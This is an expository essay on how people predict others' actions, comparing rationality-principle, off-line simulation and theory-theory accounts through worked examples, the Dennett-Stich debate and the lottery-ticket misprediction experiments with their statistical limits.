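# Rationality-principle and mental-simulation accounts of predicting other people's actions

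## Two ways to predict what someone will do

People routinely predict one another's actions. A driver judges whether an oncoming car will give way, and a chess player tries to predict the opponent's next move. In the simplest case, an observer knows what another person (the target) wants and what the target's situation is, and must predict what the target will do. Sometimes the observer must also consider the target's beliefs, since people act on false beliefs too.

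Philosophers and psychologists have offered two main kinds of explanation for how people predict each other's actions. On rationality-principle accounts, the observer assumes that the target will pursue their goal efficiently and works out which action would do that. On simulation accounts, the observer applies their own decision-making to the target's problem and takes the result as the prediction. The older question is which account better explains how people make these predictions. A newer open question is which of these processes, if either, training would produce in a trained predictor, a machine-learning system that has learned to predict human behaviour or text.

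### Working out the efficient action

In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely describe an interpretation that links an action, a future state that serves as its goal, and the constraints of physical reality. Under their rationality principle, a goal explains an action if and only if the action is the most justifiable one towards that goal that the constraints allow. Their *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) expresses this as the assumption that actions realise goals "by the most efficient means available". An observer can use this assumption to predict what someone will do.

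1. Fix the goal.
2. List the actions that would reach it in the situation as it stands.
3. Compare what each would cost the target, and predict the cheapest.

Many later models soften the last step with a softmax choice rule, a formula that makes better options more probable without making them certain.

In these three steps, the observer considers the terrain and the goal as the observer sees them, without considering the target's mind. Csibra and Gergely call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance, and they think it works for adults too, as long as the target's beliefs about the world are accurate. It fails when the target acts on a false belief, because the action then looks like a poor means to the goal. To handle such cases, the observer can keep the same principle but work out what would be efficient if the world were as the target believes it to be.

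The procedure also needs a measure of effort, and distance alone is not enough. According to Csibra and Gergely's *Teleological understanding of actions*, infants treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient than one with more, but do not treat a short path as better if the agent has to squeeze through a narrow gap to use it. Strictly, the comparison requires detailed knowledge of how a body moves and how much effort each movement takes. Observers who lack this knowledge can rely on geometry or count steps. They learn more by watching others and by moving about themselves, so their estimates of another person's effort can depend partly on their own bodies.

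### Letting one's own decision process run

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, reject the simulation account but explain it clearly. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or test a model in a wind tunnel. Just imagining the wind tunnel wouldn't help, because the engineer would have to rely on what they already know about planes to work out how the imagined one would behave. Predicting people is different because every observer has a working human mind that can serve as the model.

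A person's decision-making system normally takes in beliefs and desires and produces a decision, which passes to the mechanisms that control movement. Simulation theorists, among them the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, propose that an observer can predict another person's action through off-line simulation, which uses the same system with its link to movement cut. The observer feeds the system pretend beliefs and desires that match the other person's, which the observer may not share. The system reaches a decision in its usual way, and the observer expects the other person to carry it out rather than acting on it.

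Goldman later divided the process into three stages, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997). The observer runs the simulation and ends up in a pretend state, identifies its kind by introspection, and then judges that the target is in a state of that kind. Gordon thinks the introspective stage is unnecessary. On both accounts, the observer needs no knowledge of how decisions come about. According to Goldman's formulation, quoted by Davies (1994) in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, simulation succeeds if observer and target start from the same or relevantly similar states and the same or a similar process carries each of them forward. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues infer from this the two ways a simulator can go wrong. Either the observer's decision system differs from the target's, or the observer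 has given their own system the wrong pretend inputs.

Wrong inputs are the more likely source of error. By default, the observer attributes their own current states to the target without adjustment, a strategy Gordon calls total projection. This works well enough when the two people are in much the same situation. When they differ, the observer has to hold back some of their own beliefs and preferences during the simulation, which takes effort. Simulation theorists therefore expect egocentric errors, in which observers mispredict because they attribute their own knowledge, preferences or feelings to the target.

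### The parcel and the bad knee

To compare the two procedures, suppose a neighbour has to collect a parcel from a depot. One route is 600 metres long and climbs 40 metres over a hill, and the other follows a flat road for 1,000 metres. For a healthy walker like the neighbour, each metre of climb takes as much effort as 5 metres on the level, so the hill route is equivalent to 600 + (40 × 5) = 800 level metres and is easier than the road. The observer has a bad knee, for whom each metre of climb takes as much effort as 15 metres on the level. For the observer, the hill route is equivalent to 600 + (40 × 15) = 1,200 level metres, so the road is easier.

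An observer who applies the rationality principle using the effort a typical walker needs will predict that the other person takes the hill, and the observer's own knee won't affect the prediction. But if the observer has learned how much effort hills take mainly by limping up them, and so uses a figure of 15, the observer will predict the road by the same three steps. Replacing 15 with 5 changes the prediction back to the hill.

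An observer using simulation pretends to want the parcel and lets their own decision process run. Unless they correct for it, their own dread of slopes affects the result, and they predict that the other person will take the road. If they also manage to pretend that they have sound knees, they predict the hill instead.

| Procedure | Without correction for the knee | With correction |
|---|---|---|
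| Rationality principle, costs of a typical walker | Hill | Hill (nothing to correct) |
| Rationality principle, costs from the observer's own walking | Road | Hill |
| Off-line simulation | Road | Hill |

An observer who wrongly says "road" may have simulated without adjusting, or may have reasoned correctly from a bad estimate of effort. Simulation explains the error more naturally because it produces the error by default, whereas an efficiency account needs the extra assumption that the observer estimated the effort from their own body.

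Both methods also have to account for what the neighbour believes. Suppose a fallen tree has closed the hill path and the neighbour has not heard. An observer who reasons only from the real terrain will wrongly predict that the neighbour will take the road, and so will a simulator who projects their own knowledge of the tree. To predict that the neighbour will set off up the hill, the first observer has to work out the best route given what the neighbour believes, and the simulator has to pretend that the path is clear.

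Habit is harder on both. Say that the hill path opened only last week, and that the neighbour has walked to the depot by the road every Friday for years. Both procedures, with every correction in place, predict the hill. The neighbour, thinking about something else, takes the road. The rationality principle misses this because the road is no longer the efficient means. The simulator misses it because the simulation produces a considered decision and the neighbour never made one. Nichols and colleagues do point out that any part of the mind could in principle run off-line, which would include whatever part stores habits, but the observer's habits come from the observer's walks. (The observer who forgot about the knee gets this one right, by luck.)

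Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested nearly this case with 264 adults. Participants watched an agent on a map travel from work to home by the shortest route, either twice or eight times, before a new shortcut opened. After two repetitions, 94% predicted that the agent would take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% did. But in a study of virtual mazes that they cite, most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened later. The drop from 94% to 86% need not mean that participants expected the agent to act out of habit, since an agent who takes the same route eight times may simply seem to like it. In a follow-up that asked about up to 100 days of commuting and never mentioned habit, the number of days made no reliable difference to the predictions.

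Yet the same researchers found that people can predict habits when the situation suggests them. In another experiment, a new employee learns that his office door jams if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 when the knobs in his home turned clockwise and 41 when they turned counter-clockwise. In the counter-clockwise case, people leaned slightly towards predicting that he would turn the knob the way he had just been told would jam the door. A calculation of efficiency would not give that answer, so the participants seem to have drawn on something they knew about how people behave.

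### Theory-theory need not assume rationality

According to theory-theory, people predict what others will do by using a body of knowledge about how minds work. This knowledge, which philosophers often call folk psychology, is mostly tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. Some theory-theorists think children build it up from evidence, much as scientists do, while others think a good part of it is innate.

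The best-known law of theory-theory is the practical syllogism: if someone desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to perform that action. Theory-theory differs from accounts that rest on efficiency alone, though the two are easy to confuse because such a law makes people look sensible and simulation theorists oppose both views. The practical syllogism alone can't predict whether the neighbour will take the hill or the road, because the neighbour correctly believes that either will lead to the parcel. To predict that, a theory-theorist has to add a law about effort. The theory can also include laws that don't portray people as rational, such as that people in a hurry fall back on routine or that a certain drug makes people drowsy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a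 Theory* (1997), even the core principles need support from generalizations about what people typically do.

Theory-theory requires the observer to attribute beliefs and desires, but the teleological stance does not. An observer can therefore use either one without the other. Someone who expects the neighbour to take the road out of habit is using a theory of how minds work without assuming that the neighbour will act efficiently. An infant who expects a moving shape to go straight to its goal once an obstacle has gone may be assuming efficiency without any concept of a mind. An observer who works out the efficient action given what the target believes is using both, because the rationality principle is then one of the laws in the observer's theory of mind.

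If people often predict plainly inefficient actions, that is evidence against an account based on efficiency alone. A theory-theorist, however, can say that folk psychology has a law for such cases, and can explain a wrong prediction by saying that a law is missing or mistaken. Nichols and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, but it also makes theory-theory hard to refute, at least until someone says in advance what the theory contains.

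### Off-line and information-based simulation

"Simulation" also has a more familiar meaning. A forecaster can predict when a forest fire in Yellowstone will reach the surrounding towns by running a computer model with equations for wind, moisture and tree density. Nichols and colleagues call this information-based simulation, because the model consists of information about the thing it models. Hardly anyone doubts that people can do something similar in their heads. The claim that they can take their own decision-making off-line is far more contentious, and Nichols and colleagues complain that Goldman supported it with research on the less disputed ability.

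The two accounts differ on whether ignorance of psychology should make predictions less accurate. Off-line simulation does not draw on knowledge of psychology, so ignorance should not matter, whereas predictions from an information-based model can only be as good as the information in it. Nichols and colleagues therefore propose testing whether observers make mistakes when they predict behaviour they probably know nothing about.

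The rationality principle specifies what the observer works out but not the mechanism, so a person could satisfy it by simulating. An observer might predict the neighbour's route with a planner, a procedure that searches the possible routes for the most efficient one. If the observer uses the same planner for their own errands, they are simulating off-line. If the planner is a separate model, built from what the observer knows about how walkers choose, the simulation is information-based and belongs with theory-theory. Both may predict exactly the same route. The rationality-principle and off-line simulation accounts make different predictions when the decision process that observer and target share is not fully efficient, because off-line simulation will reproduce the flaw, whereas a calculation of the best action will leave it out.

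Philosophers have disagreed about how much the choice of mechanism matters. Jane Heal imagined a mind with two decision mechanisms that follow exactly the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and the other for imagined ones. She held that a definition of simulation should not depend on whether minds are built like that. Susan Hurley argued that it must, because simulation essentially involves reusing a mechanism for something other than its primary function. Without reuse, she argued, nobody could tell a simulation from a very good theory. Jerry Fodor suggested to Stich and Nichols that the decision system may itself consult a tacit theory of decision, in which case an off-line simulator uses a theory after all. Stich and Nichols hold that simulation theorists are right if the prediction comes from the observer's own decision system, whatever that system contains, and that theory-theorists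 are right if it comes from knowledge stored elsewhere.

Stich and Nichols count any stored body of information about a subject as a theory of it, including information held in a neural network's connection strengths. By that standard, almost anything a trained network does is theory. A more useful test for trained predictors is whether the parts of the network that predict people's choices also make the system's own. A system that only predicts makes no choices of its own, so by this test any planner that training builds inside it would have to be information-based.

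## Assumed rationality and the simulation proposal, 1971–1989

### Beliefs and desires a target ought to have

Philosophers proposed that people predict one another by assuming rationality, and psychologists looked for this assumption in infants only much later. In 1971 Daniel Dennett introduced the idea of an intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour an observer can usefully predict by treating it as rational. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares this method with two others. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts from the laws of physics, or from a rough grasp of them, like a cook who knows what happens when a pot stays on the burner too long. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will work as designed, and can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. A chess computer is too complicated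 for either approach, so its opponent does better to take the intentional stance and ask what a good move would be.

When the target is a person, the observer starts with the beliefs the target ought to have. Dennett's rule is that people believe the truths that matter to their interests and that their experience has made available to them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The observer then works out the desires the target ought to have, starting with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort and adding desires for whatever the target thinks will help satisfy them. Finally, the observer predicts that the target will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires.

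Dennett's rule about beliefs correctly predicts what the neighbour will do in the fallen-tree example. A neighbour who has stayed indoors has had no chance to learn that the hill path is closed, so they will set off up the hill. Csibra and Gergely's teleological stance keeps Dennett's assumption of rationality but does not attribute beliefs and desires.

Donald Davidson's principle of charity makes a similar assumption a condition of understanding anyone. An interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language has to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent with one another to work out what the words mean. Davidson was explaining what makes interpretation possible, though, rather than how an observer makes a prediction.

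### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011), objects that people are often irrational and that observers know it. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. An astronaut might set the controls wrongly and send his craft into a spin because the computer was down and he made a mistake working out the setting by hand, or because he could see an asteroid through the window and forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither could be true of an ideally rational agent. People's desires also depart from ideal rationality, as when a man allergic to chocolate, who knows that one taste will give him hives for a week, stares at a bar by the checkout and then buys it.

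In the essays Stich was criticising, Dennett answers that observers keep assuming that the target is rational for as long as they can. When a prediction fails, they first suppose that the target lacked some information or wanted something else. He may not have heard, for example, or may not know English. Observers give up the assumption only in extreme cases, and then predict from patterns they have noticed in the target's behaviour, which is a form of the design stance. Dennett also holds that beliefs that really are irrational cannot be described coherently from the intentional stance.

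Stich replies with the example of a boy who gives him the wrong change at a lemonade stand. Stich assumes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat his customer out of two cents. It is also coherent to say that a man has miscalculated his checking account balance. Stich is surely right that observers explain mistakes this way.

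Stich also considers the argument, which he finds hinted at in Dennett's work, that natural selection favours true beliefs and so produces mostly rational creatures. He answers that selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. For example, an animal with plenty of other food does well to avoid everything that resembles a food that made it ill, even if most of what it avoids is harmless.

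In *True Believers*, Dennett says that the observer starts from perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require, but he leaves the difficult cases for another occasion. Revising downward would deal with the boy at the lemonade stand only if the observer knew where to revise, and the observer cannot learn from a theory of ideal rationality that small boys are bad at subtraction. The observer needs either some knowledge of the mistakes people make or a mind prone to the same mistakes.

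Stich thinks that observers use themselves as the standard. He credits the idea to W. V. Quine, who wrote in 1960 that people attribute beliefs by imagining themselves in the speaker's state of mind. Stich illustrates it with two factory workers who both fall short of ideal rationality by failing to draw a conclusion that follows from what they know. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to halt an operation that leads to an explosion. His data implied the danger, but only through a theorem that nobody proved until six months later, so he has a good excuse. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees the light, does nothing, and says that it just never occurred to him to give the order. His listeners will suspect a hidden motive because they can't imagine making that mistake themselves, whereas they might have made Oscar's.

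Dennett later called the two approaches the normative principle and the projective principle. An observer following the normative principle attributes the beliefs and desires that the target ought to have, while one following the projective principle attributes those that the observer would have in the target's circumstances.

### Gordon, Heal and Goldman

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, working independently, each published a simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman followed in 1989. All three rejected theory-theory, but they described the alternative differently.

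Gordon's "Folk Psychology as Simulation" starts with how people predict their own actions. In a passage that Davies quotes, he imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks himself what to do now. Only the footsteps are pretend, since he really believes that an intruder would be the likely cause and would be awful. He answers with a decision, which he doesn't carry out. To predict someone else's action, he adjusts for the relevant differences between himself and that person and again decides what to do. A nervous observer who wants to predict a retired police officer therefore has to decide as someone who isn't afraid of burglars, which is more than asking what he himself would do in the officer's place. For Gordon, this imaginative identification with the target is the core of the theory, and the idea of a decision system running off-line is a plausible addition.

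Gordon also suggests how observers explain actions that have already happened. Suppose a stranger approaches a couple in a restaurant and speaks to them in a foreign language. The stranger might have a question and know no other language, or might want to impress them or make them laugh. The observer looks for beliefs and desires that would lead the observer's own decision system to the same action. Many combinations will work, and Gordon proposes that people prefer the one that requires them to pretend the least, by departing least from how they see the world themselves.

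Heal's *Replication and Functionalism* (1986) contrasts two strategies. An observer using the functional strategy treats beliefs and desires as internal states and works out what they will cause from knowledge of how such states usually interact. An observer using the replicative strategy thinks about whatever the target is thinking about. Heal finds this strategy much more plausible as an account of what people do. To predict a friend's answer to an arithmetic problem, for example, the observer solves the problem, thinking about the numbers and not about the friend's mind. Heal later restricted the proposal to rational thought. Heal and Goldman also disagree about what kind of claim it is. Goldman treats simulation as a hypothesis about cognitive processes, which experiments could refute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heal argued in 1998 that it is true a priori that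 simulation plays a substantial role in how people understand each other.

Goldman's "Interpretation Psychologized" is mainly about how observers attribute mental states. The observer works out what the target can see and infers that the target has the beliefs the observer would have in the target's position. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the observer also assumes that the target has the same basic likings, for things such as food, love and warmth. The observer then uses these states as pretend inputs to the simulation. Goldman accepts that people often skip this process and rely on generalizations learned from experience, but he thinks those generalizations originally come from earlier simulations.

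The encyclopedia uses an example to explain the disagreement between Gordon and Goldman over introspection. Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. On Goldman's account, the observer pretends to believe both things and arrives at the pretend belief that Fido enjoys watching television. The observer then recognises by introspection that this state is a belief, and attributes it to Tom. On Gordon's account, the observer imagines being Tom, asks whether Fido enjoys watching television, answers yes, and concludes that Tom believes it. Gordon took this idea from Gareth Evans, who pointed out that people find out whether they believe something by asking whether it is true.

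Peter Carruthers has objected to both Goldman's and Gordon's accounts. Goldman's implies that some people could introspect normally yet be unable to attribute mental states to others, and Carruthers finds no such cases. Against Gordon, he argues that asking about the world may reveal what someone believes but is unlikely to reveal their goals or decisions. This is a serious problem if the observer has to state what the target has decided. It matters less for predicting actions, because on Gordon's account the pretend decision directly becomes an expectation of what the target will do, without the observer having to classify it as a decision.

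### The argument from economy

The main attraction of simulation is that it is cheap. People already have a decision process because they need one for their own lives, so a separate theory of how people decide looks redundant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has lost a credit card. To predict that this person will report the loss, an observer who relies on theory needs a law such as the following:

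If S wants to avoid q, believes that p will lead to q unless S does x, and does not expect x to cause anything S minds more than q, then, other things being equal, S will probably do x.

An observer who imagines losing their own card reaches the same prediction without using the law. Gordon argues that a person's thinking follows the same rules during a simulation as it normally does, so nobody needs to store a second copy of those rules.

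Stich and Nichols reply that this counts only half of what prediction requires. An observer needs both information about how people behave and a mechanism for applying it to the case at hand. Simulation theorists don't have to posit separate information, because the decision system already embodies it, but they have to add machinery that takes the system off-line, supplies it with pretend inputs and treats the output as a prediction about someone else. Theory-theorists have to posit the information but can use a mechanism people already have. People predict how physical objects will behave, which they cannot do by off-line simulation, so they must already have some way of applying stored knowledge, and with small changes it could apply knowledge about people as well. Stich and Nichols conclude that neither side can claim the simpler theory until there are working models to compare. That seems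 fair, although in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* Gordon still counts the reduced need for information in his favour.

Goldman's other arguments are weaker. He points out that philosophers who try to state the laws of folk psychology tend to produce vague or inaccurate ones, which is odd if everybody uses those laws all the time. But linguists haven't written down a complete grammar of any language either, and speakers don't judge grammar by off-line simulation. Introspection also gives the simulation account little support. Chess players report picturing the board from their opponent's side, but people trying to remember how many windows their house has also report walking through it in their imagination, and they can only be drawing on stored knowledge of the house.

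Stich and Nichols took Gordon's argument from child development more seriously. In the experiment he cites, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box, while three- to four-year-olds say that he will look in the cupboard. Gordon thinks this is to be expected if the younger children cannot yet adjust for beliefs that differ from their own. Stich and Nichols point out that these children don't want the chocolate themselves, yet they predict that Maxi will go and get it, so they must already be adjusting for his desires. Simulation theory is compatible with children learning to pretend desires before beliefs, but it did not predict that order. Theory-theory can explain the result equally well by supposing that children learn how beliefs lead to actions before they learn how people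 come to have false ones. Stich and Nichols thought that experiments on misprediction would do more to separate the two accounts.

### The suspension bridge

A more radical objection is that simulation is just another way of using a theory. Dennett raised it in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981), before any of the three simulation papers appeared. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what they will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind will depend on what they know about physics. Dennett asks why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. In both cases, he argues, the pretender needs knowledge of what they are imitating, and that knowledge must be something like a theory.

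In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, someone who believes that a bridge cannot hold more than its own weight pictures a three-ton elephant on a two-ton bridge and imagines the bridge collapsing. The imagined collapse comes entirely from their false belief about bridges. If imagining another person's decision works the same way, the simulation account reduces to theory-theory.

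Heal and Goldman accept the point about bridges but deny that it applies to people. An observer has to rely on knowledge of bridges to predict how one will behave, because a person is nothing like a bridge. But people are very similar to one another, so the observer can predict another person's action by running their own decision process. Goldman calls this kind of simulation process-driven, as opposed to theory-driven.

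Frank Jackson revived the objection in 1999. He argued that if simulation works only between similar minds, an observer who simulates someone must assume that the two of them are similar. The observer must derive that assumption from a general principle, such as that human beings are psychologically alike. Because this principle is a piece of theory, Jackson concluded that simulation depends on theory.

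One answer is that a process can depend on a fact without anyone knowing it. Salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, whether or not anyone knows what that structure is. Similarly, simulation succeeds because people are alike, and it would succeed even if the observer had never considered whether they are.

This answer works, and there is another reason to resist Jackson's conclusion. Even if observers do believe that people are psychologically alike, that belief is too general to produce a prediction. It doesn't imply that the neighbour will take the hill, or that somebody who hears footsteps in the basement will call the police. Similarly, a cook may well assume that the guests' tongues work like the cook's own, but still has to taste the soup to find out whether they will think it too salty.

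The distinction between simulation and theory therefore still holds, but it applies most clearly to the step from beliefs and desires to a decision. Observers often need knowledge of other people before they can take that step. To simulate the neighbour correctly, the observer has to know that the neighbour has sound knees and hasn't heard about the tree. Some of this knowledge is about one person, but some is general, such as that people don't usually know about events they had no chance to see or hear about. Similarly, an engineer testing a model plane in a wind tunnel needs enough theory to know which features of the plane to copy. Perner, in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, noticed a consensus emerging in the 1990s that simulation is virtually necessary in some cases and doubtful or impossible in others.

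### Resemblance, reuse and Heal's two mechanisms

Simulation theorists still need a definition of simulation that excludes the use of a theory. The simplest definition is that one mental state simulates another if the two resemble each other in some significant respect, such as their content or effects. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana and someone elsewhere is picturing one. The mental picture resembles Lisa's experience, so it counts as a simulation of that experience. But resemblance is symmetrical, so Lisa's experience would also count as a simulation of the picture, which is clearly wrong. Goldman therefore added that the simulating state must be fulfilling one of its functions by resembling the other. This condition excludes Lisa's experience, because resembling mental pictures is not a function of seeing, but it plausibly allows the mental picture, since one function of mental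 pictures may be to resemble visual experiences.

Hurley objected that this definition still counts some theorizing as simulation. A brilliant reasoner called Rosanna might know so much about vision that she could work out a mental picture of a banana from that knowledge. Her picture would resemble Lisa's experience and fulfil its function, but she would have produced it as theory-theory describes. Hurley therefore defined simulation as reuse, which requires the same type of mechanism to produce both the simulation and the state it simulates. Under this definition, Rosanna's picture is not a simulation, but an ordinary person's is, because they picture a banana by reusing the mechanism they see with.

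Goldman pointed out that reuse is not sufficient either. Someone who uses their visual mechanism to picture the Golden Gate Bridge is not simulating Lisa's experience of a banana. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft combined resemblance and reuse, and Goldman later moved towards a mixed definition as well. Suppose Frank is standing outside a café, wants a beer, believes he can buy one inside, and decides to go in. An observer at home imagines having the same desire and belief, and reaches a pretend decision to go in. On the combined definition, the pretend decision simulates Frank's because it resembles his and comes from the same type of decision mechanism.

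Heal imagines a mind with one decision mechanism for real beliefs and desires and a matching one for imagined ones. If human minds worked like this, Frank would decide with the first mechanism and the observer would reach the matching pretend decision with the second. This looks like simulation, but the observer does not reuse the mechanism for real decisions, so the case is a problem for any definition of simulation that requires reuse. Heal therefore wants a more abstract definition that makes no claim about mechanisms.

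A defender of reuse can deny that this is a clear case of simulation, or say that intuitions matter little when the aim is to define a technical term for an empirical theory. Currie and Ravenscroft also give two reasons to doubt that human minds are like this. One mechanism is simpler than two, and people's real beliefs affect the decisions they make in imagination. In Gordon's example, the imagined footsteps lead to a decision only when combined with his real beliefs about intruders. A mechanism that accepted only imagined beliefs would need a pretend copy of every relevant real belief.

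Heal's case makes the dispute partly about mechanism, because a mind with two such mechanisms would make exactly the same predictions as a mind with one. So if simulation requires reuse, the accuracy of people's predictions cannot show whether they simulate. Showing that would require evidence that the same mechanism produces both their own decisions and their predictions of other people's. There is evidence of this kind for vision. Patients with left neglect, who don't perceive the left half of the scene in front of them, also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. The equivalent for decisions would be a disturbance to people's own choices that also distorted their predictions of other people's choices. If simulation is defined without any claim about mechanism, it is harder to say how it differs from using a tacit theory with the same principles. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*,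 Heal agreed with Davies that the dispute might be illusory and thought this harder to avoid than he had suggested.

The intentional stance is neutral about mechanism, so it cannot settle the matter. Stich describes Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same actions by a different method. The same beliefs and desires predict what all three will do. But Sally may respond faster than Mary, and may not make the same errors. An observer built like Ruth could therefore predict Mary's errors by running its own processes, but one built like Sally would need to know what errors Mary makes.

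## What systematic mispredictions show, 1992–2026

### The argument from error

A correct prediction rarely shows how the observer reached it, because a good theory and a faithful simulation give the same answer. Mistakes can be more informative. An off-line simulation can fail only if the observer's decision process differs from the target's or the pretend inputs are wrong. Suppose that observers and targets come from the same population, that the observers know everything relevant about the situation, and that most of them still make the same mistake. Neither kind of failure seems to explain this, so the observers are probably relying on a wrong or incomplete theory of how people behave. Stich and Nichols put forward this argument from error in 1992.

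Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, illustrates the reasoning with an inner tube that slides down a spiral waterslide and drops off the end. Many people think the tube will keep curving as it falls. Someone who tested this on a scale model might misjudge where the model tube landed, but their errors would scatter on both sides of the right spot. People's actual errors all lie on one side, as they would if people believed curved motion tends to continue.

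Stich and Nichols state their test in terms of cognitive penetrability. They call a capacity cognitively penetrable if a person's knowledge or ignorance of its subject affects how well they perform. For example, someone who uses their grasp of mechanics to predict the path of a thrown ball will do badly if that grasp is poor. But an English speaker guessing which sentences other speakers will find ungrammatical can rely on their own sense of what sounds wrong, without knowing anything about other speakers' judgements. Nichols and colleagues find it quite plausible that people do this by simulation, as the psychologist Paul Harris suggested, but they doubt that people predict actions this way.

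Zenon Pylyshyn had used the term differently, for capacities that a person's other beliefs and desires can influence. A self-contained folk-psychology module would be impenetrable in his sense but still penetrable in Stich and Nichols's, because its predictions could only be as good as the information inside it.

The argument from mispredictions supports theory-theory by elimination. Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, treat theory-theory and off-line simulation as mutually exclusive and as the only serious candidates. Because they count any stored information as a theory, an error shows that the observer used some information about people but reveals very little about its content. If people simulate only some of the time, an error on one task doesn't show how they make predictions on other tasks.

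Heal rejected the test itself, denying that predictions made by simulation have to be cognitively impenetrable. This seems right, since an observer who has read about a quirk can allow for it when deciding what to pretend. She also argued that errors about irrational behaviour do not count against her version of the theory, because she claims only that people simulate intelligible steps from one thought to another. That protects her version, but it leaves open how people predict the large amount of behaviour that irrational influences affect.

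### Lottery tickets

The main test case came from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. She sold $1 tickets for a football pool at an insurance agency a few days before the Super Bowl. Some buyers could choose their ticket, and others had to take the one she offered. The day before the game, she asked what they would sell it back for. Buyers who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, while the others wanted $1.96. Choosing a ticket does not change its chance of winning, so Langer called this an illusion of control. Nichols and colleagues prefer to call it the Langer effect, which leaves the cause open.

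In 1992 Stich and Nichols told some undergraduates how Langer had run her experiment and had them guess how it turned out. The students predicted no significant difference between the two conditions. Harris and Goldman objected that this was a poor test of simulation, because Langer's buyers had each experienced one condition and had owned their tickets for days, whereas the students heard about both conditions within a minute or two and might easily have pretended the wrong things. Stich and Nichols agreed that the criticism was fair.

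Nichols and colleagues therefore designed a better experiment. They told 30 people that they would get a ticket in a $30 lottery for judging whether 15 sentences were grammatical. Half chose one of three tickets, and half were given one without a choice. About five minutes later, the experimenter said that he might need to buy some tickets back and asked each person to write down a price. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for much more, so the effect did not depend on Langer's long delay.

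Next, 77 observers watched one of two videotapes of a man going through the same procedure. The man was working with the experimenters, and the tapes differed only in the first two minutes, when he either chose a ticket or received one. The observers used the same answer sheet as the sellers to predict his grammar judgements and his price. Several predicted absurdly high prices, so Nichols and colleagues also analysed the results without answers above $15. The two groups' price predictions did not differ significantly in either analysis.

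| Average price | Ticket chosen | No choice |
|---|---|---|
| Langer's buyers | $8.67 | $1.96 |
| The 30 sellers | $6.29 | $1.60 |
| The 77 observers' predictions | $7.82 | $9.37 |
| The same, without answers above $15 | $4.62 | $3.47 |

Nichols and colleagues argue that neither kind of simulation error can explain this. The observers came from the same population as the sellers and would presumably have behaved like them. They had watched the whole procedure, and every observer interviewed afterwards correctly remembered whether the man had had a choice. The same observers predicted his grammar judgements with 84% accuracy. Theory-theorists can easily explain the misprediction by holding that folk psychology contains no information about the Langer effect.

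### Failed replications and small samples

Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and two colleagues then ran four experiments under the conditions that Nichols and colleagues had used, and never found the difference between sellers who had a choice and sellers who did not. Their report came out in 1995, before the chapter it criticised. They suspected that unpublished failures might far outnumber the published successes. They thought that the effect, if it existed, depended on an unknown combination of factors, such as how personally the experimenter dealt with the seller or what the seller did while waiting. In that case, nobody could be sure that the observers had seen the right combination.

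Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that the sellers in the failed replications were presumably Austrian, whereas Langer's and their own were American, and that culture might matter. Their main answer was that their argument does not depend on the effect being easy to reproduce, because simulation theory implies that people who watch the procedure will predict whatever the sellers do. The tape contained every factor that Kühberger and colleagues had listed, and people predict well in everyday life from much less information, for example when they judge whether another driver will let them merge. Kühberger and colleagues had also suggested that seeing the man on the tape might have discouraged the observers from simulating. Nichols and colleagues answered that people can usually see those whose actions they predict, so this defence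 would leave simulation with little to explain.

The main answer works only if choosing a ticket really did raise the sellers' prices. With 15 people in each group, the choice group's average could instead have been much higher because a few people who happened to want a lot for their tickets were randomly assigned to it. In that case, the observers could not have predicted the difference, however well they simulated the sellers.

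The observers' result is also less clear than it looks. With groups of 38 and 39, researchers would detect a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation about four times in five, but one of one-third only about three times in ten. Nichols and colleagues give no standard deviations. If about 35 observers in each group remained after the exclusions and their answers had a standard deviation of $4, the 95% confidence interval for the difference they predicted would run from about −$0.80 to $3.10. That interval would exclude a difference as large as the sellers' $4.69, but not one about two-thirds as large.

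The sellers' difference is even less certain. Nichols and colleagues report only that p was below .05, which allows an interval from just above zero to about $9.40, and that would overlap a good deal with the observers' interval. A significant difference in one experiment and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two differences are unequal. Nichols and colleagues would have needed to test that directly, and their samples were probably too small for such a test. They can fairly claim only that their observers did not predict a very large effect.

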